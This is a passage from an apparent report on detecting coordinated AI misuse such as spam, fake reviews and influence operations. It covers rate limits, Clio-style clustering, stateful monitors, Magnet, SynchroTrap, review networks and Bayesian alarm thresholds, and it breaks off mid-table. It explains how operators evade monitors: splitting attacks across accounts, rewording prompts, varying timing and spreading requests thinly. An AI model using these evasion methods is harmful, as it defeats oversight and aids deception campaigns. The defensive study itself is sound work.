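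Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, reported in September that Amazon had cut its limit to two titles per week in each format, such as e-book or paperback. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) also identifies the weekly cap as the real change this year, since Amazon's AI disclosure rule has stayed the same. The new limit is about a tenth of the 2023 allowance, but it still permits 104 books a year, more than almost anyone could write without AI. The NBER figures end before this change, so they don't measure its effect.

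### What a limit costs the operator

Amazon's allowance is still generous, but it does force anybody who wants to publish thousands of books a year to run many accounts. An AI company's limit can do the same to a spammer, particularly if the company also finds and bans accounts quickly:

messages per account = daily limit × days until the company bans the account

An account limited to 100 requests a day and banned after seven days would produce 700 messages, so AkiraBot's operator would have needed 600 accounts to reach 420,000 websites. If we assume, for illustration, that a usable account cost $1, the accounts would have added $600 to the operator's costs, as much as 20 customers paid in a month. Cutting the limit to ten requests a day would raise that to $6,000, or 200 monthly payments. That might well ruin a business selling a $30-a-month service, but it would probably matter less to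 a government that pays for propaganda.

Spending caps also protect customers whose keys are stolen. A thief with a Start-tier customer's key can run up at most $500 in charges each month, or less if the customer has set a lower cap.

The number of requests is almost no help in working out what an account is for. A furniture shop's customer-service program could easily send 1,000 requests a day, the same number as each of AkiraBot's keys, and an alarm at that level would flag both. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have to look at what the requests had in common.

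## Grouping similar requests across accounts

AkiraBot repeated the same instruction, so a search for its exact text would have found the requests however many accounts they came from. Few campaigns are so uniform, since an operator can reword a prompt as easily as a message. To find campaigns that vary their prompts, a company has to group requests by meaning, then pick out the few suspicious groups from the many that contain ordinary requests from honest people.

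### From five requests to two groups

Suppose that five accounts each send one marketing request:

| Account | Request | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write a friendly note to a candle shop, offering to raise its Google ranking | (0.96, 0.28) |
| B | Tell a bakery how our SEO service could bring it more visitors | (1.00, 0.00) |
| C | Draft a warm hello to a dog groomer who is hard to find in searches | (0.94, 0.35) |
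| D | Write an Instagram caption for my bakery's new sourdough | (0.28, 0.96) |
| E | Describe my lavender candle for my online shop | (0.00, 1.00) |

A search for shared words would pair the two requests about bakeries and the two about candles. An *embedding* model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors here are invented and have only two numbers each. The first roughly measures how much the request is about selling a service to another business, and the second how much it is about promoting the writer's own product. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which don't correspond to anything a person could name.

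To compare two vectors, a program multiplies their first numbers together, does the same with their second numbers, and adds the results:

similarity of A and B = (0.96 × 1.00) + (0.28 × 0.00) = 0.96

similarity of A and E = (0.96 × 0.00) + (0.28 × 1.00) = 0.28

Each of these vectors has a length of 1, so the highest possible similarity is 1. If the program groups requests with a similarity of at least 0.8, accounts A, B and C end up in one group and D and E in the other.

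The company then scores each group by adding up the suspicion scores of its requests. Suppose a small model rates the first three requests 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 and the other two 0, and the company investigates anything above 0.7. No single request comes close, but the first group totals 0.8, so a stronger model or a person reads its three requests side by side. They may come from one spammer with three accounts or from three web designers who have never met. Grouping doesn't show which, but it leaves the reviewer only one group to read.

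### Clio and summaries of summaries

Anthropic's Clio applies this method to whole conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A cheap model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details, and the system computes an embedding of the summary. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into them. It starts with an initial centre for each group, assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps. A stronger model then reads a sample from each group and gives the group a title. Analysts can sort the groups by size, growth or safety classifier score.

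In the 2024 version, this cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations of average length, and nearly all of that went to writing the summaries. A million conversations would have cost about $490, so expense is not a major obstacle to checking a large service regularly.

How requests are grouped depends on what the summaries describe. If they give only the topic, the two candle requests above might share a group. If they describe the task, the sales pitches are separated from the product descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues also mention summarising a user's style of prompting, which could reveal one operator's template even when the subject changes.

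Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. In another case, many accounts had used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for a single violation of that kind, but it removed these because they were coordinated. Clio also led investigators to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations had varied their text enough to get past a search for matching strings.

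These cases show that the method can find real campaigns of the kind that per-request safeguards miss, but not how many it missed. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 artificial conversations, and it put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. But recognising a conversation about marketing is much easier than recognising that its author is a spammer.

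When used for ordinary research, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts, to protect privacy. This would also remove the activity of a spammer with only a handful of accounts, so the safety team's version keeps small groups and lets authorised staff trace them to accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. They treat its groups as leads, and Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on them.

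Sumers and colleagues' method, summarising the summaries, usually examines one account in depth, while Clio covers many. The second summary assigns the account to one of several tiers of harm, which determines whether a person reviews it. The model's instructions include examples for each tier but also require it to report obvious harm that isn't on the list. In one case it flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. This flexibility is useful against spam, because nobody can list every form it might take. The two methods also work well together. Clio could find 50 accounts with similar requests, and the account reports could show what else each had been doing.

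Anthropic has continued to use both Clio and the summaries. It credited them, along with its classifiers, with helping it find and ban the accounts in its March 2025 misuse cases, which included a business running influence networks for several clients. It credited all the techniques together, so the statement isn't evidence of how much Clio or the summaries contributed. By August 2025, Anthropic was describing Clio mainly as a way to measure how people use Claude, and the summaries as the way to spot harm that appears only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations.

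Grouping similar requests could catch operations that volume limits miss, such as one in Bangladesh that Anthropic described in 2026. One person used 29 accounts in rotation to run a program that asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts, all in support of the Awami League party. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, which is three or four per account. No sensible volume limit would have stopped accounts that made so few requests, but grouping could have linked them because hardly anyone else would ask for that combination of items.

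Anthropic says it has since built detections around the operation's "behavioral signatures", which might include the format of its batches. It did the same after the Kenyan operation that asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time, but that investigation began with a tip from OpenAI, which had seen the operator return to its service.

### A monitor that works in real time

Clio analyses conversations after they happen, which may be too late to stop a cyberattack. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that groups requests as they arrive and is "stateful", meaning that it keeps information from earlier requests. They designed it to catch hackers who divide an attack among several accounts so that each account seems to be doing routine engineering.

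To produce attacks for the test, they had one model plan the solution to a hacking exercise and give separate pieces of the work to other agents, which didn't know the purpose. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only a fifth as often as earlier kinds. The new monitor works as follows:

1. A small model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads each request in its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
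2. The system computes an embedding and compares it with the average vector of every existing group.
3. If the nearest group is similar enough, the request joins it and slightly shifts its average. Otherwise the request starts a new group.
4. Each group keeps a list of its most suspicious requests, without exact duplicates.
5. If the new request has a high score, or if the group has collected enough suspicious ones, the model reads the new request together with the worst of the earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

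In the last step, a group qualifies only if its highest scores add up to more than a set total and several of them exceed a minimum. The model is instructed to give more weight to similar steps in different sessions than to repetition within one session.

Comparing each new request with group averages keeps the monitor fast. If a service had sorted a million past conversations into 5,000 groups, for example, it would compare each request with 5,000 vectors instead of a million. About 99% of requests didn't have to wait for the second reading, so they took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor.

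Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks among harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants, and repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic. One version of the test had ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the other had 100. For comparison, they ran GPT-4.1 mini as an ordinary monitor at a range of thresholds. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

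| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | False positive rate | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With grouping | 2.35% to 3.09% | 81.1% to 87.2% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 2.72% | 75.0% |
| 100 | With grouping | 1.47% | 65.8% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | With grouping | 4.30% | 85.0% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 9.01% | 85.0% |

Grouping helped at both levels of traffic. In the last pair of rows, it halved the number of harmless conversations the monitor interrupted, with no change in the amount of misuse caught. GPT-4.1 mini dates from 2025, and a current model would probably improve both monitors' results.

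The grouping monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary one. On a measure that reflects the slowest detections, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before the grouping monitor stopped them and 37.2 before the ordinary one did. This comparison slightly overstates the gain in speed. It counts a missed campaign as detected at the very end, and this version of the grouping monitor caught 85% of campaigns while the ordinary monitor caught 68.3%, so some of the improvement comes from catching more campaigns as well as from catching the same ones sooner.

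According to Brown and colleagues, grouping's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The figures in the table don't show this clearly, because they compare the monitors at different false positive rates. Grouping gained between 6 and 12 percentage points with ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, and about 11 points with 100. The figures do show that the task gets harder, since at the higher ratio the grouping monitor caught slightly fewer campaigns even with a higher false positive rate (4.30% instead of 3.09%).

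Detection is probably harder still on real services. The hypothetical service described earlier had 499 honest requests for each abusive one, about five times as many as the harder version of this test. Even at a false positive rate of 1.47%, a service would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

Six testers with full knowledge of how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They could sometimes delay detection by changing superficial details so that related requests fell into different groups. In response, the researchers had the monitor check several neighbouring groups at once.

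In their most useful discovery for spam, the testers found by accident that the monitor also caught many *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. It caught them because people trying to break a model tend to use variants of one prompt repeatedly, even under new user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when it had seen more related activity in other sessions. Extra activity within a single long conversation made little difference after the first few thousand tokens.

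### What a monitor should remember

An earlier test used a much simpler memory. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about biology and cybersecurity that leading models refused to answer, then had a weaker model break each one into harmless-looking parts. For each simulated user, their monitor kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts out of as many as 400, and a model judged the user from those.

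The measure was AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the list raised the AUC from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. A much smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Such a list seems to help more when the model reading it is good at combining evidence, so newer models should benefit more.

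The test assumed the company could trace all the prompts to one user, which is often the hardest part of finding a campaign. Mixing in many harmless prompts still caused far more false alarms with every model tested.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) argues against ranking messages by suspicion. A login page looks harmless until the same user also asks for an email that directs people to it, and by then a monitor that keeps only the most suspicious messages may have discarded the page. Magnet instead uses a checklist for each kind of attack. Experts list the attack's components, and a model checks off those that the AI has produced for a user in any session. The system flags a user who has collected a set share of one attack's components.

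Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios about phishing and making an incendiary weapon. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure that is low if either is low. Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Keeps the 20 messages most similar to known attacks | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
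| Magnet | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any memory across sessions. The checklist raised recall by only three points over the list of 20 messages, or about five more attacks detected if half the scenarios were attacks.

Repeated messages caused a larger difference. When Isak and Dressman included 25 copies of one session, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the list and from 73% to 66% for Magnet, because the copies took up places on the list. But the results were erratic, and with 15 copies the list did better than Magnet. They are also weak evidence against the online monitor of Brown and colleagues, which removes exact duplicates and compares requests with each other instead of with descriptions of known attacks.

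The two studies also found different effects from harmless material. Adding harmless sessions barely affected any of Isak and Dressman's detectors, but harmless prompts made detection considerably worse in the 2025 benchmark. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark's harmless prompts covered the same technical subjects as the harmful ones, while Isak and Dressman took much of their harmless material from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. If so, the benchmark is the better guide to spam, where harmless and harmful requests can be almost identical.

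Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether 17 versions of monitors raise the alarm at the right time, using about 6,200 records of AI agents (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). An alarm counted as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. On tasks split into parts, one of the best monitors had an AUC of 0.95 and caught 93% of the harmful cases while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. But its first alarm was well timed in only half of the harmful cases, and no other monitor did better. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparations that were harmless in themselves.

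Each record in this test is a single conversation, so the test provides no evidence about linking accounts. It does give a reason for caution in applying any of these results to spam. A monitor that read the whole conversation for signs of harmful intent had an AUC of 0.96 on split tasks. On prompt injection, in which harmful instructions are hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email, the same monitor scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

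### Easier to group, harder to judge

None of these four tests includes spam, fake reviews or invented citizens. They deal with assembly, mostly in cybersecurity, where the monitor has to link different tasks to the same attack. One agent may read a script, for example, while another examines network traffic. A spammer's repeated requests should be much easier to group, and the examples of Clio's keyword spammers and the repeated jailbreaks both support this.

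Judging whether a group of requests is misuse is harder than grouping them. The purpose of a cyberattack may become obvious once a monitor puts its pieces together, but 1,000 similar sales messages could still come from an honest agency.

The online monitor might never examine them, because it sends a group for a second reading only if some of its requests are suspicious on their own. If every sales message scored 0.05, a group of 100,000 could miss that second reading as easily as a group of ten. Magnet has a similar problem because its checklist ignores repetition. Even if an expert added "unsolicited sales message" to the list, AkiraBot's first request would match that item and the other 419,999 would change nothing. Both designs suit attacks in which each new part adds something. They would need to score groups differently to catch a campaign whose harm lies in the number of copies.

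A better spam score would count how many accounts share a template and how closely their requests match, while allowing for the many honest reasons for a match. Everyone who uses the same app sends requests with the same standing instruction, and hundreds of people who took the same marketing course may paste in the same prompt. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, a user wanted a caption for a video about why local small businesses should use video marketing. Clio grouped the request with social media captions on all sorts of topics, and a spammer's captions could easily end up in the same group.

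An operator's work is sometimes mixed. A group built around the Kenyan operator's template would contain political tweets and posts for retail brands. A reviewer who read only the retail posts might mistake the operator for an ordinary marketer.

For fake reviews, grouping works better when the company compares requests about the same product. A group of everyone who wants help with a product review would be huge and mostly innocent, but 300 five-star reviews of the same kettle, requested through 40 accounts whose users describe themselves as different buyers, would be very hard to explain honestly. The summaries therefore need to keep the name of the product, while for AkiraBot they would need to drop the name of the business.

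Small campaigns remain difficult to detect. Because k-means assigns every conversation to some group, the seven tweets in the Fish Food batch would probably be lost among thousands of other political posts. The online monitor can start a new group for anything unusual, but seven tweets about the news wouldn't stand out.

Fast detection matters less for spam than for cyberattacks. A cyberattack may be over within hours, so a weekly search would often come too late. At AkiraBot's estimated rate, a weekly run of a tool like Clio would have let through at most 21,000 messages, or 5% of the total, if the first run caught the campaign. For this kind of campaign, a slow, thorough search with human review is probably a better use of resources than a monitor that must decide instantly.

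Researchers could fairly easily set up a controlled test by mixing requests based on AkiraBot's published prompt with those of real marketing agencies, spreading both over many accounts, and counting how many accounts of each kind a monitor flags. The monitor would probably flag most of the AkiraBot accounts and many of the agencies' too. To separate them, a reviewer would need evidence from outside the requests, such as the accounts' payment details or what happened to the messages after they were sent.

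## Detecting coordination where the messages are posted

An AI company that finds 1,000 similar sales requests can only guess what happened to the messages. The social network or review site that carried them can see the posts, when they were posted, what device each account uses, which accounts it follows, and which links or products it has promoted. A phone carrier can see that a new SIM card has texted 5,000 numbers in a day and that hardly anyone has replied.

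Rewording the messages with a language model changes none of these records. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year, describes covert influence networks on Facebook and Instagram that all used generative AI, whether to make profile photos or to generate posts automatically. Meta still identified them through the accounts' behaviour, technical traces and links to each other. One commercial network in Israel used an AI company's API to write comments that fitted each conversation, and Meta removed more than 1,200 of its accounts.

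This is good evidence that fluent, varied text doesn't protect a network by itself, though it covers only the networks that Meta found.

### What each company can see

In August 2026, OpenAI and Meta both reported on the International Burke Institute, a front for a Russian influence campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the institute called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) says the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write promotional posts. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

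Meta removed 24 accounts and Pages, which had a few hundred followers in total, and found that the operators had spent about $6,400 on advertisements. They paid mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. That mix of currencies is odd for an institute in Israel, and OpenAI could not have learned of it from requests for promotional posts. Meta's follower counts understate the campaign's audience, because some associated channels on Telegram, which neither company runs, had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers.

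An AI company may see very little of what a campaign publishes. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, released on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian-controlled research centre in Latin America and a separate Iranian operation. The Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. Searching ChatGPT's outputs for batches of similar propaganda would therefore have missed most of the Russian operation.

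The internal reports were also valuable because they set out what the operators were trying to do and what they thought they had achieved, which is information social networks don't receive in a document like that. After investigating the claims, OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, higher than any other it has disrupted.

The platforms would have struggled to detect this operation too. The centre's local employees worked in good faith, so their accounts would have behaved like ordinary users' accounts. The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). That is about 14 articles per name, so an editor who accepted one would have seen only a freelancer with a modest record. NPR reports that the campaigns aimed at established news outlets seem to have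 reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The detection methods in this section work best on fake accounts, so they may miss the more effective campaigns.

Anthropic points out that an AI company may see an operation during planning, while a social network usually sees it once its material is circulating. Operators also ask AI models for technical help. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that requested code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. A company that manages social media for clients might want the same code, but such a request is a better clue to coordination than a request for one political comment.

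### Accounts that repeatedly act together

A platform can look for groups of accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at nearly the same time. The classic example is SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues built and tested at Facebook and described in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014). They reasoned that people who buy likes or followers usually want a certain number by a certain date, and that the seller has a limited number of machines. The seller's accounts therefore tend to act on the same targets, or from the same internet addresses, at around the same time.

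For each action, SynchroTrap records the account, the time and the target. Two accounts' actions match if they have the same target and fall within a set period of each other, such as an hour. The program then compares each pair of accounts:

similarity = matching actions ÷ (first account's actions + second account's actions − matching actions)

Suppose that five accounts comment on four news posts in one day:

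| Account | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:05 | 13:05 | 18:00 | |
| B | 9:20 | 13:40 | 18:30 | |
| C | 9:50 | 13:20 | | 21:00 |
| D | 15:00 | | 18:10 | 10:00 |
| E | | 14:10 | | 21:20 |

A and B commented on the same three posts, never more than an hour apart, so their similarity is 3 ÷ (3 + 3 − 3) = 1. A and C match on two posts, which gives 2 ÷ (3 + 3 − 2) = 0.5. A and D both commented on posts 1 and 3, but their comments on post 1 were six hours apart, so only post 3 counts and their similarity is 1 ÷ (3 + 3 − 1) = 0.2.

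If the program links every pair with a similarity of at least 0.4, A, B and C form a group and D stays out. E also joins because it matches C on two posts and scores 2 ÷ (3 + 2 − 2) = 0.67, although it has no matches with A. Letting an account join through a single member helps the program follow a campaign whose accounts work in shifts, but it can also pull in a bystander who resembles one of them.

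Facebook's version compared accounts over longer periods, such as a week, and discarded groups of 200 or fewer, because its security team had found that almost every account in larger groups was malicious.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's staff checked random samples from each of the five activities SynchroTrap monitored. They confirmed 99.0% of the sampled accounts caught liking pages, 99.7% of those following people on Instagram, and all of those from the other three activities. Facebook's existing detectors for three of the activities had missed at least three-quarters of the accounts SynchroTrap caught. The study doesn't estimate how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed, and discarding small groups must have raised its precision but made it miss some campaigns.

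SynchroTrap doesn't use the text of messages, so it would work as well on 1,000 different comments as on 1,000 copies. But operators can also vary the timing, and they don't need AI to do it. The mathematical limit that Cao and colleagues give for the damage from an attacker with unlimited accounts is too high to matter in practice. For a week divided into hours, their formula allows up to about 2 × 10⁴⁹ active accounts per target.

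Their economic argument is more convincing. A customer who wants 10,000 likes by Friday won't accept them spread over six months, and comments on a news story are of little use after a few days. The system is weaker against accounts that act only once or twice, because they leave too little to compare. Verifying an account on X costs about ten cents, so an operator can afford many such accounts.

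The 2013 accounts probably ran on much simpler software than operators have now. A language model could give each account its own interests and working hours, which would make matches rarer. But many operators still leave obvious traces. Meta's 2026 report describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated religious, political and celebrity posts to find victims for gift-card fraud. The operators had not hidden that a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of the accounts.

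### Products that share reviewers

Sellers who buy fake reviews can be detected in a different way, because they recruit reviewers from a limited pool of people. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) used this to find the products involved. Research assistants visited private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offered refunds in return for five-star reviews, and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. The comparison group was 2,714 competing products that appeared in the same searches.

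The groups had about 16,000 members each on average. Another dataset in the study shows that 6.1 million people had reviewed products in Amazon's home and kitchen category. If every product got 100 reviewers at random from those 6.1 million people, then across 600 pairs of products, only about one reviewer in total would have reviewed both products in a pair. If the sellers of both products in each pair recruited from the same Facebook group instead, the total would be about 375. Real shoppers don't choose at random, since someone who buys a kettle may also buy the matching toaster, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if many shoppers did this.

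He and colleagues drew a network in which a line joined any two products with a reviewer in common. For each product they measured, among other things, how often the products connected to it were also connected to each other. Honest products tended to have scattered connections, while those with bought reviews formed tight clusters. The researchers trained a program on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, using the network and other kinds of evidence:

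| Evidence | AUC | Review buyers caught | Other products flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 0.890 | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 0.874 | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Words in the reviews | 0.857 | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All of these | 0.932 | 83.2% | 11.9% |

Shared reviewers were narrowly the best single kind of evidence. He and colleagues suggest that the high catch rate is especially useful to a platform that wants to avoid false positives. The last column is evidence against this, since the network method flagged more than twice as many comparison products as the word-based method did. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, and some of those products' sellers may have bought reviews without the researchers knowing.

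The stronger reason to use the network method is that it should keep working for longer. People wrote these reviews in 2019 and 2020, before sellers could easily get a language model to write them. As models write more of the reviews, wording will probably become a worse clue, but sellers who recruit from the same Facebook group will still share reviewers.

He and colleagues also tried to find suspicious products without labelled examples. They sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups, and two groups containing 3.4% of the products held about 70% of the suspected review buyers. This result is partly circular because the researchers had no independent record of who bought reviews in that category. They used their own program to identify suspicious products, and that program relied heavily on the same network.

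A seller could avoid detection by using a new account for every review. On Trustpilot, the suspicious reviewers of AkiraBot's SEO service had only one earlier review each, which leaves very little network to analyse. Using new accounts is more expensive on Amazon if the seller wants the reviews to count as verified purchases, because each account has to buy the product. Shared reviewers also don't prove who paid for the reviews. The sellers that He and colleagues observed bought reviews only for their own products, but the researchers warn that banning those sellers would give competitors a reason to frame them.

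### One agency and 70 newsrooms

The operation Anthropic calls GTG-54002 left evidence in Claude's records and on the open internet. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, which used one Claude account to fill about 70 fake news websites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for audiences on six continents. They posed as independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists and a matching X account for each site. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the articles and spread them.

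The agency had no consistent politics. It had Claude write some original articles and rewrite others from the work of real journalists. It sometimes slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. It also added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. Anthropic concludes that the agency was selling influence to clients.

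The network's best-documented interest was the Democratic Republic of Congo. It published 318 articles about the country, typically supporting its government's position on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. These were less than 4% of the total, so much of the rest may have been meant to make the sites look like real news outlets or to improve their search rankings. Anthropic suspects that at least one client had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but it could not identify any clients and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

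The requests followed a rigid template that specified the same data format, exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the site, so that software could publish the result automatically. Grouping the requests by similarity would have been easy, but they would have looked much like those of an honest publisher that had automated its website.

The evidence outside Claude was harder to explain away. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The agency had adjusted the tone for each region, and many X accounts spread the links at the same time. The agency had registered the sites' domain names from France within a ten-week period and ran all the sites on shared infrastructure, where a common identifier tied them to a single operator. Most of the commenting accounts were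 created in June and July 2025, while the agency was setting up the sites.

Dozens of real newspapers may publish the same wire service report within three minutes, and a newspaper chain may run all its titles on the same servers, so neither pattern proves deception. But real newspapers normally credit the wire service and name their owner, and their reporters exist. The agency running the sites could have avoided the matching publication times by delaying each article by a few random hours. To hide the shared infrastructure, it would have had to set up and maintain dozens of separate arrangements.

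Anthropic found the account during a wider investigation into influence operations in the region, so the timing was only part of what exposed it. Anthropic banned the agency before the sites had built a real audience, and most of the articles it identified drew little visible response. X presumably had login and device records for more than 300 of the accounts, which might have revealed the network without Anthropic's help. But nobody could have learned from X alone that one Claude account was writing the articles.

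### Honest coordination and missing evidence

Honest people coordinate too. If a charity asks 300 supporters to comment on a minister's posts at noon every day for a week, their actions will match as closely as those of many fake accounts. Fans promoting a new album and employees sharing their company's announcements may do the same. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020), then Facebook's head of security policy, acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour.

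Meta tries to deal with this through a policy that applies only when accounts deceive people about identity as well as coordinate. The charity's supporters would normally pass this test because they use their own names and 300 different phones. A shared internet address is also weak evidence, because a few addresses in the SynchroTrap study each had more than 100,000 Facebook users in a day.

Marketing teams are harder to distinguish from fake networks. An agency that runs 20 brands' accounts from one office will use the same devices for many of them and synchronise their posts. It may also put tracking codes in the posts to measure which ones work. The gift-card fraudsters used similar codes, which Meta compares to those in legitimate marketing. Unlike a fake network's accounts, the agency's accounts openly belong to the brands, but a program that looks only at timing and devices can't detect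 this difference.

Some fake accounts stay inactive for a long time. Meta disabled about 575,000 accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that someone had apparently stockpiled so they would look established when a scammer needed them. Most had no posts or connections to analyse. Meta caught them partly through oddities at registration and partly through their names, which a program had assembled from Hindi letters without regard for the language. Meta compares one of these names to calling a person "SSSSS KKKKK". Any current language model could supply believable Hindi names, so the next batch may not have this flaw.

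Automated searches can also miss small networks. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Meta removed six Facebook accounts and four Pages that Russian operators had disguised as local and Ukrainian media. The Pages had about 15,200 followers, but SynchroTrap would have discarded a group with so few accounts. Meta found the network through an investigation, which takes far more staff time per account than an automated search.

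Outside researchers now have fewer ways to check the platforms' work. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Review sites are easier to study because they publish much of the necessary evidence. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) describes a method that uses only public data. The method identified 92.2% of the Amazon reviewers whom the researchers had independently seen being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that sellers had promoted in Facebook recruitment groups.

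Those are strong results for people without access to Amazon's private records, especially since the reviews come from real buyers and look authentic. But the 92.2% is recall, which doesn't measure how many honest reviewers the method would wrongly flag. The study also estimates that about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases on Amazon is part of a structure that looks like coordinated recruitment. Some of those reviews may be by honest customers who happened to buy a product whose seller was also paying for positive reviews.

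## Setting the alarm threshold and limiting false accusations

One sales message to a candle shop reveals almost nothing about its sender, but several hundred from the same account may be enough to justify a ban. To act on such weak evidence, a company needs a way to add it up and a threshold for raising the alarm. The threshold should be high enough to avoid accusing honest marketers, but low enough that the company can act before the campaign is over.

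### Adding up weak evidence

Bayes' rule, which gave such a discouraging result for single requests, also works for a series of them. Each request multiplies the odds of abuse by its likelihood ratio. Statisticians usually take logarithms so that they can add instead of multiplying:

log-likelihood ratio = ln(share of abusive accounts' requests that look like this ÷ share of honest accounts' requests that look like this)

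Suppose that 60% of a spammer's requests are for messages to strangers, compared with 50% of an honest marketer's. Each request for such a message adds ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) = 0.18 units of evidence of spamming, and each request for anything else subtracts 0.22, because ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) = −0.22. On average, a spammer's account gains about 0.02 units per request (0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22), and an honest account loses about as much.

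If one account in 10,000 is abusive, the odds that a given account is abusive start at 1 to 9,999, which has a natural logarithm of −9.21. A 90% probability of abuse means odds of 9 to 1, with a logarithm of 2.20. The log odds therefore have to rise by 11.41, which takes about 570 requests at 0.02 per request.

| Probability that the account is abusive | Evidence needed | Requests |
|---|---|---|
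| 50% | 9.2 units | 460 |
| 90% | 11.4 units | 570 |
| 99% | 13.8 units | 690 |

Most of those requests are needed to overcome the low starting probability of abuse. Once the company has enough evidence to put that probability at 50%, another 110 requests raise it to 90%.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If banning an honest business does nine times as much harm as leaving a spammer alone, a ban does more good than harm only when the probability that the account belongs to a spammer is above 90%. A lower threshold makes sense for a step that hardly affects the customer, such as asking a reviewer to look at the account.

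At 1,000 requests a day, each of AkiraBot's keys would have reached 570 requests in about 14 hours. Moonshot's average account, at six requests a day, would have taken 95 days, and 30 days of logs would have held only 180 of its requests, worth 3.6 units. A company could delete the text of requests on schedule and keep only the running total, but if that total triggered an alarm, a reviewer could not check most of the requests behind it.

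### Dividing a campaign among 100 accounts

An operator can also keep each account's total low by spreading the requests:

| How the operator sends 570 requests | Evidence in each total | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|
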